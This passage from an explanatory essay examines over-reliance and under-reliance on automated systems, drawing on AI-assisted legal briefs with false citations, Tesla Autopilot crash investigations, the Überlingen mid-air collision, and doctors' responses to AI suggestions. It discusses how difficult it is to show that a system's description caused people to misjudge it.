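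Finally, checking takes time, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file bad citations still win because they were right on the merits. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI, but granted part of his motion. The judge wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse". That may be a fair rule of professional conduct, but it isn't evidence of what the lawyer knew.

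### What crash investigators found out about drivers' beliefs

Car crash investigators have looked more closely at what users understood. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Autopilot steers and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to limited-access highways, but this road had junctions.

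The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2017 that the car driver's pattern of Autopilot use showed over-reliance and a lack of understanding of the system's limitations. It also blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way, and Autopilot's design for letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods. The system's limitations were documented, but the investigation could not show that a clearer manual would have changed how he drove.

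Another crash suggests that even detailed knowledge of a failure may not prevent over-reliance. In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered into a barrier where the lanes of a motorway divide in Mountain View, California. The driver, who was killed, had told people close to him that the car had veered towards that spot before, so he apparently knew exactly where the system might fail, which no manual would have told him. In its 2020 report, the board attributed his failure to react to over-reliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a game on his phone.

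In 2024, the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation that had reviewed 956 crashes involving Autopilot. The regulator described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It criticised the system's weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention, and suggested that the name "Autopilot" could mislead them. As in the Super Cruise experiment, the effect of the name is hard to separate from that of everything else drivers had seen and read. Because the investigation began with crashes, it can't show how common such false beliefs were among drivers in general.

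### Why under-reliance leaves few records

One of the clearest official accounts of under-reliance concerns an older kind of automation, the collision-warning system on aircraft. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a warning system that coordinates its advice so that one crew climbs while the other descends. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend, and they kept descending after their warning system told them to climb. The other crew followed their system's instruction to descend. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

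The warning system follows fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the Russian crew faced a familiar choice between automated advice, which was right, and another source. German investigators found failings in air traffic control. They also found that the rules and manuals for the warning system were incomplete and partly contradictory.

This is about the strongest evidence an incident record provides that a description caused misplaced reliance, but the manuals were one cause among several, and nobody can repeat the flight with better ones. Court decisions, crash reports and surveys have the same weakness. They can show that people relied on a system wrongly, and sometimes what they believed about it, but they don't isolate the description as the cause.

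Investigators could reconstruct the crew's decision because recordings preserved the advice and the response, and the collision showed which advice had been right. Most under-reliance leaves much less evidence. A self-represented claimant who distrusts chatbots may miss a real precedent that a chatbot would have found, and the judgment will record only a weak argument.

Even when the system's correct advice is on file, its rejection goes unreported unless someone later discovers that the advice was correct and thinks the mistake worth reporting. A doctor who dismisses an accurate suggestion may never learn the true diagnosis, or may reach it a week later without connecting the delay to the AI. Hospitals could count how often doctors follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice if they logged each suggestion, the doctor's response and the diagnosis that later tests confirmed,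 including in cases that ended well.
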